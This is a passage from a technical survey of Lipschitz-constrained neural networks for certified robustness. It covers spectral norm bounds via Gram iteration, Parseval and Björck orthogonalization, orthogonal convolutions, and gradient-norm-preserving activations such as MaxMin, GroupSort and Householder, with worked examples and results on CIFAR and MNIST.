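A certificate needs a number that is never too small. Delattre and colleagues obtain one by repeatedly replacing W with WᵀW, which squares every singular value. The largest soon dwarfs the rest, so the Frobenius norm, which is always an upper bound, becomes a very tight one. Taking the matching root undoes the squaring. After t squarings the bound is

(σ₁^(2p) + σ₂^(2p) + …)^(1/(2p)), where p = 2^t

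For the example matrix, the Frobenius norm before any squaring is √6 = 2.449. One squaring gives 2.300 and two give 2.2884. Power iteration had reached 2.2881 from below, so the true value, 2.2882, lies between the two methods' results.

The entries grow very large, so practical code rescales the matrix at every step and restores the scale at the end. Without restoring the scale, the result would no longer be an upper bound. For a convolution with circular padding, Delattre and colleagues apply the iteration to the small matrix at each frequency and keep the largest result. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) extends the theorem to other matrix norms, and the bound stays valid for any norm where the norm of a product of matrices never exceeds the product of their norms.

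On the random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices, ten squarings gave a bound 0.0007% too high in under 2 milliseconds. A hundred rounds of power iteration took about 10 milliseconds and were less accurate. But Gram iteration needs the matrix itself, not just a way to multiply by it, and it converges more slowly when many singular values are equal. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with all singular values equal to 1, the bound is 0.34% too high after ten squarings, whereas power iteration is exact after one round.

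Small errors in the bounds for individual layers compound when the bounds are multiplied together. Delattre and colleagues computed these product bounds for whole networks and compared them with a reference from 100 rounds of power iteration with zero padding. For ResNet-18, the Gram iteration bound was 1.47 times the reference, and the bound of Singla and Feizi was 88 times the reference. For a 152-layer network, the ratios were 1.92 and about 84,000.

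In the same experiments, the program for Singla and Feizi's bound returned 2.03 for a ResNet-18 layer whose norm is 2.05. The theorem is correct, but the program evaluates the bound by power iteration, which can undershoot, so mixing the two kinds of estimate can give a value below the true norm.

### When dividing is enough

The one-step estimate is good enough for stabilizing training. If the network will be certified, it is sensible to train with this estimate and then divide each layer's final weights by their exact norm or a proven upper bound on it. This division happens only once, and the network can store the result, so predictions take no extra computation.

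Spectral normalization also lets a network discard unneeded information. Miyato and colleagues compared it with a penalty that pushes all singular values toward 1. When they widened the discriminator's layers, results got worse with the penalty but not with spectral normalization. They suggest that the penalty forces the network to use directions that would be better ignored.

This freedom is less helpful for a deep network that has to certify its predictions. The normalized example matrix has singular values 1 and 0.382, so each pass shrinks vectors along one direction to 38% of their length. Backpropagation multiplies by the transposed matrix, which has the same singular values, so gradients shrink too. If we stack ten copies with no activations between them, the product bound is 1, but the true Lipschitz constant is only 0.37, because each copy's top output direction does not line up with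 the next copy's top input direction. Two inputs at distance 1 therefore end up at most 0.37 apart, which allows only a small margin between classes.

The constraint allows every singular value to equal 1, so this waste is avoidable. But the constraint limits only the largest, and training may leave the others small. Delattre and colleagues believe that a layer retains more information when its singular values are free to vary than when they all equal 1, but they left the comparison to future work. In the ten-layer example, setting both singular values to 1 would preserve every distance exactly.

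## Orthogonal weights, from Parseval networks to exact methods

A square matrix whose singular values all equal 1 is orthogonal. It rotates or reflects its input and leaves every length unchanged. A product of such matrices also preserves lengths, so the layerwise product bound of 1 is exact for a network without activations. But an ordinary training update almost always destroys orthogonality. Some methods move the weights a little back toward orthogonality after each update, while others ensure that the network uses only orthogonal matrices.

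### Preserving the length of the gradient

A layer is gradient-norm preserving if backpropagation through it leaves the norm of a score's gradient unchanged. When every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, no layer can increase this norm, so earlier layers can't make up for a decrease in a later one. The score can therefore have a gradient of norm 1 at an input only if every layer preserves the norm there.

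Certificates are tightest when the score's slope is 1. In a two-class network with a single score and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the absolute value of the score is a certified radius, and as Brau and colleagues explain, it can never exceed the distance to the decision boundary. That distance has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, meaning everywhere except on a set of zero volume. The ten-layer stack in the last section allowed a slope of at most 0.37, so a point at distance 1 from the boundary would get a certified radius of at most 0.37.

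If all the singular values of a non-square weight matrix are 1, its effect on gradients depends on its shape. When the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, the rows of the matrix have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and backpropagation preserves the length of every gradient. When it has more outputs than inputs, the columns have these properties instead. The layer then preserves distances between inputs, but backpropagation removes any part of the gradient at right angles to the columns. For example, a layer that turns one number x into the pair (x, 0) shortens the gradient (0.6, 0.8) to 0.6.

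Anil and colleagues give a theoretical reason to use only weight matrices whose singular values all equal 1. In Theorem 2, they prove that if a network's weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 and its output has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, one can replace each weight matrix with a matrix of this kind without changing the function that the network computes.

In the proof, the gradient at a layer's output must keep its length as it passes back through W, so it has no component along any output direction whose singular value is below 1. Small changes along those directions don't affect the score. Anil and colleagues therefore raise the smaller singular values gradually to 1 and argue that the score stays constant throughout.

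This argument has a gap, because raising a singular value can move the layer's output to a region where the gradient is different. Take a first layer with two rows equal to (0.707, 0), the absolute value as activation, and final weights (0.707, 0.707). This network computes |x₁|, and its first matrix has singular values 1 and 0. Raising the 0 to 1 changes the function to the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. An orthogonal network can still compute |x₁|, with the identity as its first matrix and (1, 0) as its final weights, but finding it means changing both layers together. The theorem also covers only functions with a slope of 1 almost everywhere, which a trained classifier need not have.

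### Parseval networks

*Parseval Networks* takes its name from Parseval tight frames, which extend orthogonal matrices to other shapes. The method uses a penalty that is zero when W is orthogonal:

R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, the bars stand for the Frobenius norm and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a square matrix, the penalty equals (β/2) · Σ(σ² − 1)², summed over all singular values σ. It therefore raises singular values below 1 and lowers those above 1, whereas the spectral norm penalty in the last section acts only on the largest.

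Minimizing R fully after every training update would be slow and could move the weights far from where the update had put them. Cisse and colleagues instead let the classification loss update the weights first and then take a single gradient step on the penalty, with constant factors absorbed into β:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

For large fully connected layers, Parseval Networks applies this step to a random 30% of the rows each time. For convolutions, it applies the step to the flattened kernel, whose norm can be lower than the layer's true norm. It then divides the layer's output by the largest possible ratio between the two, which would be 3 for a 3 × 3 filter. This makes the bound valid but leaves some of the allowed slope unused. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel that copies every pixel already has norm 1, so the division would shrink its output to a third of the required size.

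A residual network adds a layer's input to its output, and the sum of two functions with Lipschitz constant 1 can have a constant of 2. Parseval networks replace this sum with a weighted average, whose learned weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the constant stays at or below 1. After each update, the method moves the two weights to the nearest pair that meets these conditions. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.3, it subtracts 0.1 from each to get 0.8 and 0.2.

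Cisse and colleagues tested 28-layer residual networks with the fast gradient sign attack, which changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases the loss. The table gives accuracy in percent. Attack size is the length of the change relative to that of the image.

| Data and network | No attack | Change of 1% | Change of about 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.6 | 76.6 | 67.2 |
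| CIFAR-10, Parseval | 96.3 | 81.8 | 69.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 95.5 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.7 | 44.6 | 34.5 |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval | 80.7 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 79.2 | 56.7 | 51.8 |

Parseval networks beat ordinary ones in every column of the table without losing clean accuracy. Adversarial training did better against both attacks in the table, although Parseval networks were ahead when the attack changed the input by about half a percent or less. The weighted averages also mattered, since the orthogonality step alone gave 61.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack, lower than the ordinary network's accuracy.

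Resisting a one-step attack is weak evidence of robustness, and the paper reports no certified radii. Its measurements inside the networks are more informative. In fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, Parseval training kept the weights' singular values close to 1, while ordinary training produced nearly as many small values as large ones. The nearly orthogonal weights also kept far more of the variation between images. In the fourth layer, 99% of the variation in the output was spread over 56% of the dimensions in the Parseval network, but only 0.5% in an ordinary network with weight decay.

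### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

The weights settle where the effects of the classification loss and the penalty balance. On CIFAR, Cisse and colleagues set β to 0.0003, so one penalty step removes only about 0.06% of a singular value's small deviation from 1. Suppose the classification loss raises a layer's largest singular value by 0.0001 at every update. The two effects then balance at a singular value of about 1.14. Across twenty such layers, the product is about 13, so a certificate computed with a Lipschitz constant of 1 would give radii about 13 times as large as the product bound justifies.

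Anil and colleagues observed this problem in their experiments on handwritten digits. Parseval training still helped regularize the network, but when they stopped training early to avoid overfitting, they could not be sure that the network had a Lipschitz constant of 1. Dividing the final weights by their norms would give a valid bound but would not raise the small singular values.

### The Björck iteration

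With β set to 0.5, the Parseval step becomes

W ← 1.5W − 0.5WWᵀW

This is the simplest form of an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971 for finding the orthogonal matrix closest to a given one. If W has no zero singular values, that matrix is W(WᵀW)^(−1/2), the polar factor of W. With Q = I − WᵀW, the inverse square root expands into I + ½Q + ⅜Q² + …, and keeping only the first two terms gives the step above. A Parseval network therefore takes one very small Björck step after each update, without iterating to convergence.

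The step keeps the singular directions of W and changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. After normalization, the example matrix from the last section has singular values 1 and 0.382. Over five steps, the first stays at 1 and the second becomes 0.545, 0.737, 0.905, 0.987 and 0.9997. Close to 1, each step roughly squares the remaining error. With β = 0.0003, five steps raise 0.382 only to 0.3825. Reaching 0.99 would take about 9,400 steps, or 24 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, even if the classification loss never moved the singular value away from 1.

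The iteration has to start from a suitable scale. The unnormalized example matrix has a singular value of 2.288, which becomes −2.56 after one step and 4.53 after two, then keeps growing in magnitude without limit. Anil and colleagues avoid this by first rescaling the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1. They can divide by a quick upper bound on the spectral norm or by the norm itself, which makes convergence faster because the singular values start closer to 1. Very small singular values grow by a factor of only about 1.5 per step, so a value of 0.001 needs about 20 steps to get close to 1, and a value of exactly 0 never changes.

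Stopping the iteration early does not break the Lipschitz bound. The curve 1.5s − 0.5s³ peaks at 1 when s = 1 and stays above −1 until s = 2, so if all singular values start below 2, none exceeds 1 in size after a single step. Rounding errors aside, this holds even if power iteration has slightly underestimated the norm. Too few steps leave some singular values too small, which makes the network flatter than it needs to be but does not invalidate the certificate.

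Anil and colleagues also move the iteration into the forward pass. They store an unconstrained matrix, run the iteration on it in every forward pass and backpropagate through the iteration, so the optimizer improves the network with its corrected weights. Parseval training instead corrects the stored weights after each update, and the next update can undo the correction. Anil and colleagues use two or three steps of the iteration during training and 15 or more at the end, then store the result.

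Each step multiplies whole matrices, which is slow for wide layers. Three steps on a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix took 0.059 seconds. A version that computes only the product of the corrected matrix with one vector took 0.0011 seconds, but its running time triples with each additional step, and at ten steps it was about 14 times slower than the original.

To test whether orthogonality was worth the extra computation, Anil and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce a high-dimensional cone, a function with slope 1 everywhere except at its tip. Networks with Björck weights fitted the cone better than spectrally normalized ones and converged in fewer updates, and the gap widened with the number of dimensions. They also found that spectral normalization rarely makes all singular values equal 1. Theorem 2 covers functions like the cone, so the experiment favors orthogonal weights more than a classification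 task might.

### Computing an orthogonal matrix from free parameters

Other methods use a formula that turns any square matrix θ into an orthogonal one, which becomes the layer's weight matrix. The optimizer updates θ without any constraint. Two of these formulas start from A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A).

The first is the matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …. Its transpose is exp(Aᵀ) = exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. The second is the Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. I + A is always invertible because a skew-symmetric matrix cannot have −1 as an eigenvalue. Transposing the formula swaps I − A and I + A, which gives the transform's inverse, so it is orthogonal too.

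In two dimensions, A contains one free number a, with −a in the opposite corner. The exponential gives a rotation by a radians, and the Cayley transform gives a rotation by 2·arctan(a) in the opposite direction. For a = 0.3, the angles are 17 and 33 degrees. Neither map can produce a reflection. The exponential can produce every rotation, but the Cayley transform only approaches a half turn as a goes to infinity.

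These formulas make the layer orthogonal for every θ, apart from rounding error and any truncation of the series. During training, each forward pass must compute a matrix exponential or inverse for every layer, and backpropagation must go through that computation. After training, one can compute each layer's weight matrix once and store it.

*Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) gives a formula that needs less computation but guarantees only that the norm is at most 1. The formula sums the absolute values in each row of WᵀW and divides the corresponding column of W by the square root of that sum. For the example matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), the sums are 6 and 4, and the rescaled matrix has singular values 1 and 0.408. If W is already orthogonal, every sum is 1 and W is unchanged. Prach and Lampert found that training brings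 the rescaled matrices close to orthogonality, so they call the method AOL, for almost-orthogonal Lipschitz.

### Optimizing on the manifold of orthogonal matrices

One can also store the orthogonal matrix itself, rather than compute it from other parameters, and update it in a way that keeps it orthogonal. The orthogonal matrices form a manifold, a smooth curved surface within the space of all matrices. For rotations in two dimensions, this surface is a circle. An ordinary gradient step moves in a straight line and therefore leaves the surface.

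Hu and colleagues developed an optimizer of this kind for LipNeXt, the network whose results at two radii appeared earlier. For an orthogonal matrix X, the basic update has three steps:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient G of the loss with respect to X.
2. Remove the part of G that points off the surface. What remains is X·S, where S = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2 is skew-symmetric.
3. Replace X with X·exp(−ηS), where η is the step size.

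The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so its product with an orthogonal weight matrix X is also orthogonal. Suppose X is the identity, the gradient G has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the step size η is 0.1. An ordinary gradient step would give a matrix with singular values 1.006 and 0.806. The skew-symmetric part of G has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Following it in a straight line would make both singular values 1.005, whereas the exponential gives a rotation by 0.1 radians, with both singular values exactly 1.

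Hu and colleagues combine this update with Adam, a common optimizer that uses running averages of past gradients. Their equation for the update includes a multiplication by Xᵀ, but their printed pseudocode omits it. Without this multiplication, the exponent is generally not skew-symmetric, so the update is generally not orthogonal.

Computing a full matrix exponential at every update would be too slow, but with learning rates around 0.001 the exponent is small, so a few terms of the series are enough. Hu and colleagues stop after the squared term if the exponent's Frobenius norm is below 0.05, after the cubic term if it is below 0.25, and after the fourth-power term if it is below 1. They compute the full exponential only for larger norms. Each update requires at most five additional matrix multiplications.

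In LipNeXt, the exponent describes only the latest change to the weights. When a layer instead computes its weights as exp(θ − θᵀ), the exponent describes the whole rotation and can be large, so a short series is less accurate. For a rotation by 1.5 radians, stopping after the fourth power shrinks vectors by about 6%.

Small errors still build up, because stopping after the squared term always makes the singular values slightly too large, by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per update. In the worst case, a million updates would raise a singular value to about 1.2. To correct this, Hu and colleagues decompose X into UΣVᵀ at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), where U and V contain the singular directions and Σ the singular values. They then replace X with UVᵀ, its polar factor, which is the same matrix that the Björck iteration approaches. The decomposition takes a lot of computation,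 but doing it once per epoch is practical.

Hu and colleagues also adapt Lookahead, a technique that regularly moves the weights halfway back to an earlier state. They add up the exponents of all updates since that state, halve the sum, and apply its exponential to the earlier matrix. Averaging the current and earlier matrices would break orthogonality. For example, the average of the identity and a quarter turn shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the polar correction lowered the CRA at 36/255 by 0.9 percentage points, and leaving out Lookahead lowered it by 0.8.

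The optimizer works for square matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no similar update that acts directly on a convolution's kernel and keeps the layer's Lipschitz constant at 1, so LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts of the image.

### Orthogonal convolutions

An orthogonal convolution needs more than an orthogonal flattened kernel, because neighboring patches overlap. Li and colleagues' method, BCOP (block convolution orthogonal parameterization), builds a k × k kernel from 2k − 1 matrices, which it orthogonalizes with the Björck iteration. The orthogonal convolutions form several disconnected sets, so gradual changes cannot lead from one to another, but Li and colleagues prove that doubling the number of channels solves this problem for the kernels that BCOP can represent. *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021) criticizes BCOP because the doubling quadruples the number of parameters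 and because BCOP cannot represent every orthogonal convolution. It introduces SOC, which applies the exponential series to a skew-symmetric convolution. Cayley layers use the Cayley transform to make the convolution's small matrix at each Fourier frequency orthogonal, and LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) uses the polar factor. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) show that the amount of computation these methods need differs mainly in how it grows with the image size and the number of channels. For an s × s image with c channels, constructing the weights takes on the order of s²c³ operations for Cayley layers and LOT, and c³ for BCOP, whatever the size of the image. The largest LOT network did not fit into 80 GB of GPU memory. SOC's computation grows only with c², but it runs several convolutions in a row for every input, even after training, whereas a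 finished BCOP kernel is as fast as an ordinary one.

Prach and colleagues' results also bear on whether layers need to be exactly orthogonal. They trained each method for 24 hours on one GPU, using the same overall architecture. On CIFAR-10, SOC had the highest CRA at 36/255, with 66.3%. CPL (convex potential layer), which guarantees only a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, came second with 65.2%, ahead of three methods designed to be orthogonal: LOT (64.6%), BCOP (61.5%) and Cayley layers (61.1%). AOL, which is not exactly orthogonal either, matched BCOP at 61.5%. Prach and colleagues saw no sign of vanishing gradients in the layers without exact orthogonality, and suggest that built-in residual connections and initialization close to the identity matter more. Hu and colleagues note that AOL and CPL layers are close to orthogonal by the end of training, which may explain why they lose so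 little accuracy by not enforcing it exactly.

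## Choosing an activation that preserves the gradient norm

Orthogonal weights preserve the gradient's length, but the activation function can still shorten it. ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and slope 0 for negative ones, so backpropagation sets the gradient entry to zero for every unit whose input is negative. If the gradient at two units is (0.6, 0.8) and the second unit is inactive, the gradient becomes (0.6, 0) and its length falls from 1 to 0.6. No other constrained layer can restore the lost length.

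### Why ReLU networks lose slope

An unconstrained ReLU network can compute the absolute value as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its first layer has weights 1 and −1, its last layer has weights 1 and 1, and each layer has spectral norm √2. Dividing each layer by √2 to bring its norm down to 1 turns the output into |x|/2. The slope is halved even though |x| has Lipschitz constant 1 and would already satisfy a limit of 1 on the network as a whole.

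Anil and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of ReLU layers avoids the problem. Their Theorem 1 covers networks with one output, weight matrices with spectral norms of at most 1, and activations that act on each unit separately, never decrease and have Lipschitz constant at most 1. ReLU and tanh meet these conditions, and so does the sigmoid. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear, apart from a constant. The proof works backward from the output:

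1. The gradient is a product of the weight matrices and, between them, diagonal matrices that hold the slopes of the activations. No factor can lengthen it, so a gradient of length 1 means that no factor shortens it either. The last row of weights, w, must therefore have length 1 both before and after the slopes dᵢ of the last activation layer multiply its entries.
2. Subtracting the two squared lengths gives Σ(1 − dᵢ²) · wᵢ² = 0. No term can be negative, so every term is zero. Each unit either has weight wᵢ = 0 and no effect on the output, or has dᵢ² = 1.
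3. An activation that never decreases cannot have slope −1, so dᵢ = 1 for almost every input. The unit only passes on its input plus a constant.
4. The last activation layer therefore does nothing nonlinear, and the weight matrices on either side of it merge into one. Repeating the argument reduces the whole network to a single linear layer.

For ReLU, step 3 means that every unit with an effect on the output is positive for all inputs.

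Like Theorem 2 in the last section, this theorem covers only functions with slope 1 almost everywhere, so experiments are needed to show how much ReLU harms a classifier in practice. The proof also suggests two remedies. The activation can decrease for some inputs, like the absolute value, whose slope is always 1 or −1, or it can act on several units together, as sorting does.

### GroupSort, MaxMin and FullSort

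GroupSort divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, which turns (x, y) into (max(x, y), min(x, y)). FullSort treats the whole layer as one group. Chernodub and Nowicki (2016), in *Norm-preserving Orthogonal Permutation Linear Unit Activation Functions (OPLU)*, had already proposed sorting in pairs so that backpropagation would preserve the gradient's norm. They wrote that no activation applied to each unit separately was yet known to do this, but the absolute value does.

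Suppose four units have the values (3, −1, 0.5, 2). MaxMin leaves the first pair as it is and swaps the second, which gives (3, −1, 2, 0.5). Near this input, MaxMin multiplies the four values by a matrix with the rows

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 0)

This is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. It has a single 1 in each row and column, so it is a permutation matrix, and multiplying by it only reorders a vector's entries. If the gradient (0.1, 0.7, 0.5, −0.5), which has length 1, arrives from the next layer, MaxMin passes back (0.1, 0.7, −0.5, 0.5), which has the same length. ReLU would set the second entry to zero and reduce the length to 0.71.

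The Jacobian changes only when two values in a pair change order. The values are equal at that point, so swapping them does not make the output jump. Reordering entries preserves every ℓp norm, so sorting also suits networks constrained in the maximum norm.

Group size does not affect which functions a network can compute, as long as the network's depth can vary. FullSort can reproduce MaxMin if biases first move the pairs far apart. Adding (0, 0, 10, 10) to the example gives (3, −1, 10.5, 12). Sorting in ascending order gives (−1, 3, 10.5, 12), and subtracting the biases leaves (−1, 3, 0.5, 2), with each pair sorted separately. This requires bounded inputs, since otherwise no fixed bias is large enough. Conversely, MaxMin layers with permutations between them can reproduce FullSort by carrying out a bubble sort, though this may take as many layers as there are units.

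MaxMin can also reproduce ReLU, because max(x, 0) is ReLU(x), so MaxMin networks can represent every function that ReLU networks can. Anil and colleagues found that sorting added little to the running time and noted that a dedicated GPU routine can make MaxMin as fast as ReLU.

### MaxMin as a fold

In the Euclidean norm, MaxMin and the absolute value are the same operation in different coordinates. Let M be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), divided by √2. It is orthogonal and its own inverse. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, write

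MaxMin(x, y) = M · σ(M · (x, y)), where σ(a, b) = (a, |b|)

Multiplying by M replaces the two values with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. For (1, 5), this gives (4.243, −2.828). Taking the absolute value makes the second entry positive, and multiplying by M again gives (5, 1).

Anil and colleagues add a constant B large enough to keep the sum positive, then apply the absolute value to both entries. Their printed formula subtracts √2·B from the first output only, but the correct formula subtracts B/√2 from both outputs.

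Converting in the other direction takes two MaxMin units for each absolute value. MaxMin turns the pair (x/√2, −x/√2) into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the weights (1/√2, −1/√2) combine these into |x|. The neighboring weight matrices can absorb all these extra matrices without exceeding a spectral norm of 1.

Taking the absolute value of x folds a sheet of paper with coordinates x and y so that the left half lands on the right half. Rotating the paper first moves the crease to another line. For MaxMin the crease is the line x = y, so (1, 5) and (5, 1) land on the same point. Folding does not stretch or shrink the paper, though it may bring points on opposite sides of the crease closer together. Applying ReLU to x instead flattens the left half onto the line x = 0.

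Repeated folds produce complicated functions. Folding a line at 0 and then at 1 gives ||x| − 1|, a W-shaped curve with slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at its corners. Anil and colleagues illustrate this with a surface made of two square pyramids, which becomes linear after three folds.

*Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (Ducotterd, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) extends this equivalence. On any closed and bounded set of inputs, 1-Lipschitz networks with the absolute value, GroupSort or parametric ReLU can represent exactly the same functions. (Parametric ReLU has a learned slope for negative inputs, here between −1 and 1, and equals the absolute value when that slope is −1.) 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks can represent only some of these functions.

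### What ReLU costs in experiments

To measure the difference, Anil and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions, which is the smallest average distance over which one must move the first distribution to turn it into the second. It also equals the largest possible value of

(average of f over the first distribution) − (average of f over the second)

among all functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1. One can train a 1-Lipschitz network to maximize this difference. Sampling error aside, the result cannot exceed the true distance, so a low value means that the network has failed to represent or learn the best function.

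In the cone test, the first distribution is a single point at the origin, and the second is uniform over the sphere of radius 1 around it. The true distance between them is 1. To reach this value, the function has to fall with slope 1 along every line from the center to the sphere, so its graph is a cone.

| Activation | 128 dimensions, depth 3 | 128 dimensions, depth 7 | 512 dimensions, depth 3 | 512 dimensions, depth 7 |
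|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Maxout | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Maxout keeps the largest value in each group and discards the others, along with their gradients. MaxMin keeps both values of each pair and does much better, but it needs depth to reach the optimum, while a shallow FullSort network can reach it. Extra depth helps ReLU very little. In two dimensions, where the best function was three cones side by side, the ReLU network also distorted the cones' shape, so multiplying its output by a constant would not correct the distortion.

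Anil and colleagues next tested the activations on images. They trained generators on MNIST handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, froze the generators, and estimated the distance between generated and real images with three-layer networks of 720 units per layer. They combined each activation with spectral normalization and with orthogonal weights from the Björck iteration. The true distances are unknown, but higher estimates are closer to them.

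| Activation | Digits, spectral | Digits, Björck | CIFAR-10, spectral | CIFAR-10, Björck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| Maxout | 1.20 | 1.95 | 1.40 | 1.76 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
| GroupSort, groups of 4 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.63 | 2.17 |
| GroupSort, groups of 9 | 1.70 | 2.31 | 1.41 | 2.23 |

Replacing ReLU with MaxMin raises the estimate on the digits by 0.41, and replacing spectral normalization with orthogonal weights raises it by 0.45. Making both changes raises it by 1.21, considerably more than the sum of the separate gains. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding gains are 0.50, 0.27 and 0.96.

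Both tests favor sorting, because the best function for a Wasserstein distance has slope 1 almost everywhere. In a third experiment, on ordinary classifiers, Anil and colleagues trained ReLU and GroupSort networks on the digits with orthogonal weights, scaled so that the Lipschitz bound was 10. At each training image they computed the largest singular value of the network's Jacobian, which is its steepest slope at that point. It was close to 10 for GroupSort but only about 8 for ReLU. The other singular values lay between 9 and 10 for GroupSort and were spread from about 4 to 8 for ReLU. A certificate would divide the margin by 10 in both cases, so if the ReLU network's slope never exceeded 8, its certified radii would be at least a fifth smaller than necessary.

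Even a slope of 8 required the ReLU network to be less nonlinear. In an unconstrained network, almost no unit was positive for more than 40% of the images. Tighter Lipschitz constraints made units positive more often. In the most extreme case, about 10% of units were positive for every image, so they acted linearly on this data. This is a milder form of the behavior that Theorem 1 predicts.

The effect on accuracy is smaller. With Björck weights, the test error on the digits was 1.54% for ReLU and 1.25% for MaxMin. FullSort had the highest error, 2.06%, although it had solved the cone problem perfectly. Anil and colleagues report that it is often harder to train. Without a Lipschitz constraint, MaxMin has no clear advantage. A 28-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 reached 95.29% accuracy with ReLU and 94.57% with MaxMin.

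### Householder activations

MaxMin folds each pair of units along a fixed line. Singla and colleagues let training choose the line. Their Householder activation takes its name from the Householder reflection, which mirrors a vector z in the plane at right angles to a unit vector v:

σ(z) = z if vᵀz > 0, and (I − 2vvᵀ)z otherwise

Both cases multiply z by an orthogonal matrix, so the gradient keeps its norm. On the boundary, where vᵀz = 0, the reflection leaves z unchanged, so the two cases agree and the function is continuous.

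Singla and colleagues also prove that only a reflection works. Suppose a function multiplies z by an orthogonal matrix Q₁ on one side of the plane vᵀz = 0 and by a different orthogonal matrix Q₂ on the other. If the function is continuous, Q₁z and Q₂z must agree for every z on the plane, so Q₁ᵀQ₂ fixes every point on the plane. The only orthogonal matrices that do this are the identity and the reflection in that plane, I − 2vvᵀ. The identity would make Q₁ and Q₂ equal, so Q₂ = Q₁(I − 2vvᵀ).

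A single reflection for a whole layer would divide its inputs into only two linear regions. Singla and colleagues therefore group the units in pairs, as MaxMin does, so m units can give up to 2^(m/2) regions. Each pair of channels has one learned angle θ, with v = (sin(θ/2), −cos(θ/2)). At θ = 90°, the condition vᵀz > 0 becomes z₁ > z₂ and the reflection swaps the two values, so the activation is MaxMin. At θ = 180°, the activation takes the absolute value of z₁ and leaves z₂ unchanged. Training starts from θ = 90°.

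They tested the change with SOC convolutions in networks of 5 to 40 layers. The table gives CRA at 36/255 in percent. On CIFAR-100, both columns include the normalized last layer described earlier. The paper's headline gains for Householder activations on CIFAR-100 are larger because they also include that layer's benefit.

| Layers | CIFAR-10, MaxMin | CIFAR-10, Householder | CIFAR-100, MaxMin | CIFAR-100, Householder |
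|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.18 | 60.12 | 31.93 | 32.64 |
| 10 | 60.86 | 61.52 | 33.32 | 34.30 |
| 15 | 61.36 | 61.92 | 33.52 | 33.97 |
| 20 | 61.87 | 61.76 | 33.48 | 34.22 |
| 30 | 59.06 | 59.90 | 32.82 | 33.72 |
| 40 | 54.39 | 58.12 | 29.71 | 32.79 |

The gain from Householder activations over MaxMin is largest at 40 layers, where it is 3.73 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.08 on CIFAR-100, but networks that deep do worse than shallower ones with either activation. At the best depth for each activation, CRA on CIFAR-10 is 61.87% with MaxMin and 61.92% with Householder. On CIFAR-100, Householder's advantage is 0.78 points.

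A Householder activation is MaxMin with a rotation before and after it, and orthogonal layers on either side can absorb those rotations. So the learned angle doesn't let the network represent any new functions, as Ducotterd and colleagues also prove. The gains over MaxMin probably come from easier training.

### Three pieces, learned splines and β-Abs

All the activations so far amount to single folds, and Prach and Lampert found a simple function that folds cannot produce. Its graph is N-shaped, rising with slope 1 until x = −½, falling with slope −1 until x = ½, and then rising with slope 1 again. The function's average slope between two points on opposite sides of the zigzag approaches 1 as the points move apart. But the first fold in a network gives points at equal distances on either side of its crease the same value in one coordinate. Later layers with Lipschitz constant 1 can't restore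 the lost distance, so the network's average slope between such points stays below 1 by a fixed amount. The same argument applies to every piecewise linear activation with only two pieces.

The N-activation has this zigzag shape, but with two learned thresholds in place of −½ and ½. It becomes the identity when the thresholds are equal and the absolute value when one is moved far away. Networks with this activation can represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function of one variable with finitely many pieces. In a test with three-layer networks on inputs from −3 to 3, N-activation networks fit the zigzag closely, while MaxMin and absolute-value networks still had a visible error after 1,000 epochs.

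This extra flexibility hardly mattered for certified classification. Prach and Lampert compared N-activations with MaxMin in nine settings, using AOL, CPL and SOC layers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. N-activations raised CRA at 36/255 in seven settings and lowered it in two, with changes between −0.6 and +0.9 points. They also had to reduce the thresholds' learning rate to a tenth, and the thresholds' starting values affected CRA much more than the choice of activation did. With AOL layers on CIFAR-10, CRA was 60.7% when half of the units started as the absolute value and half as the identity, a combination equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation. It was 56.8% with random thresholds and 51.2% when all units started as the identity.

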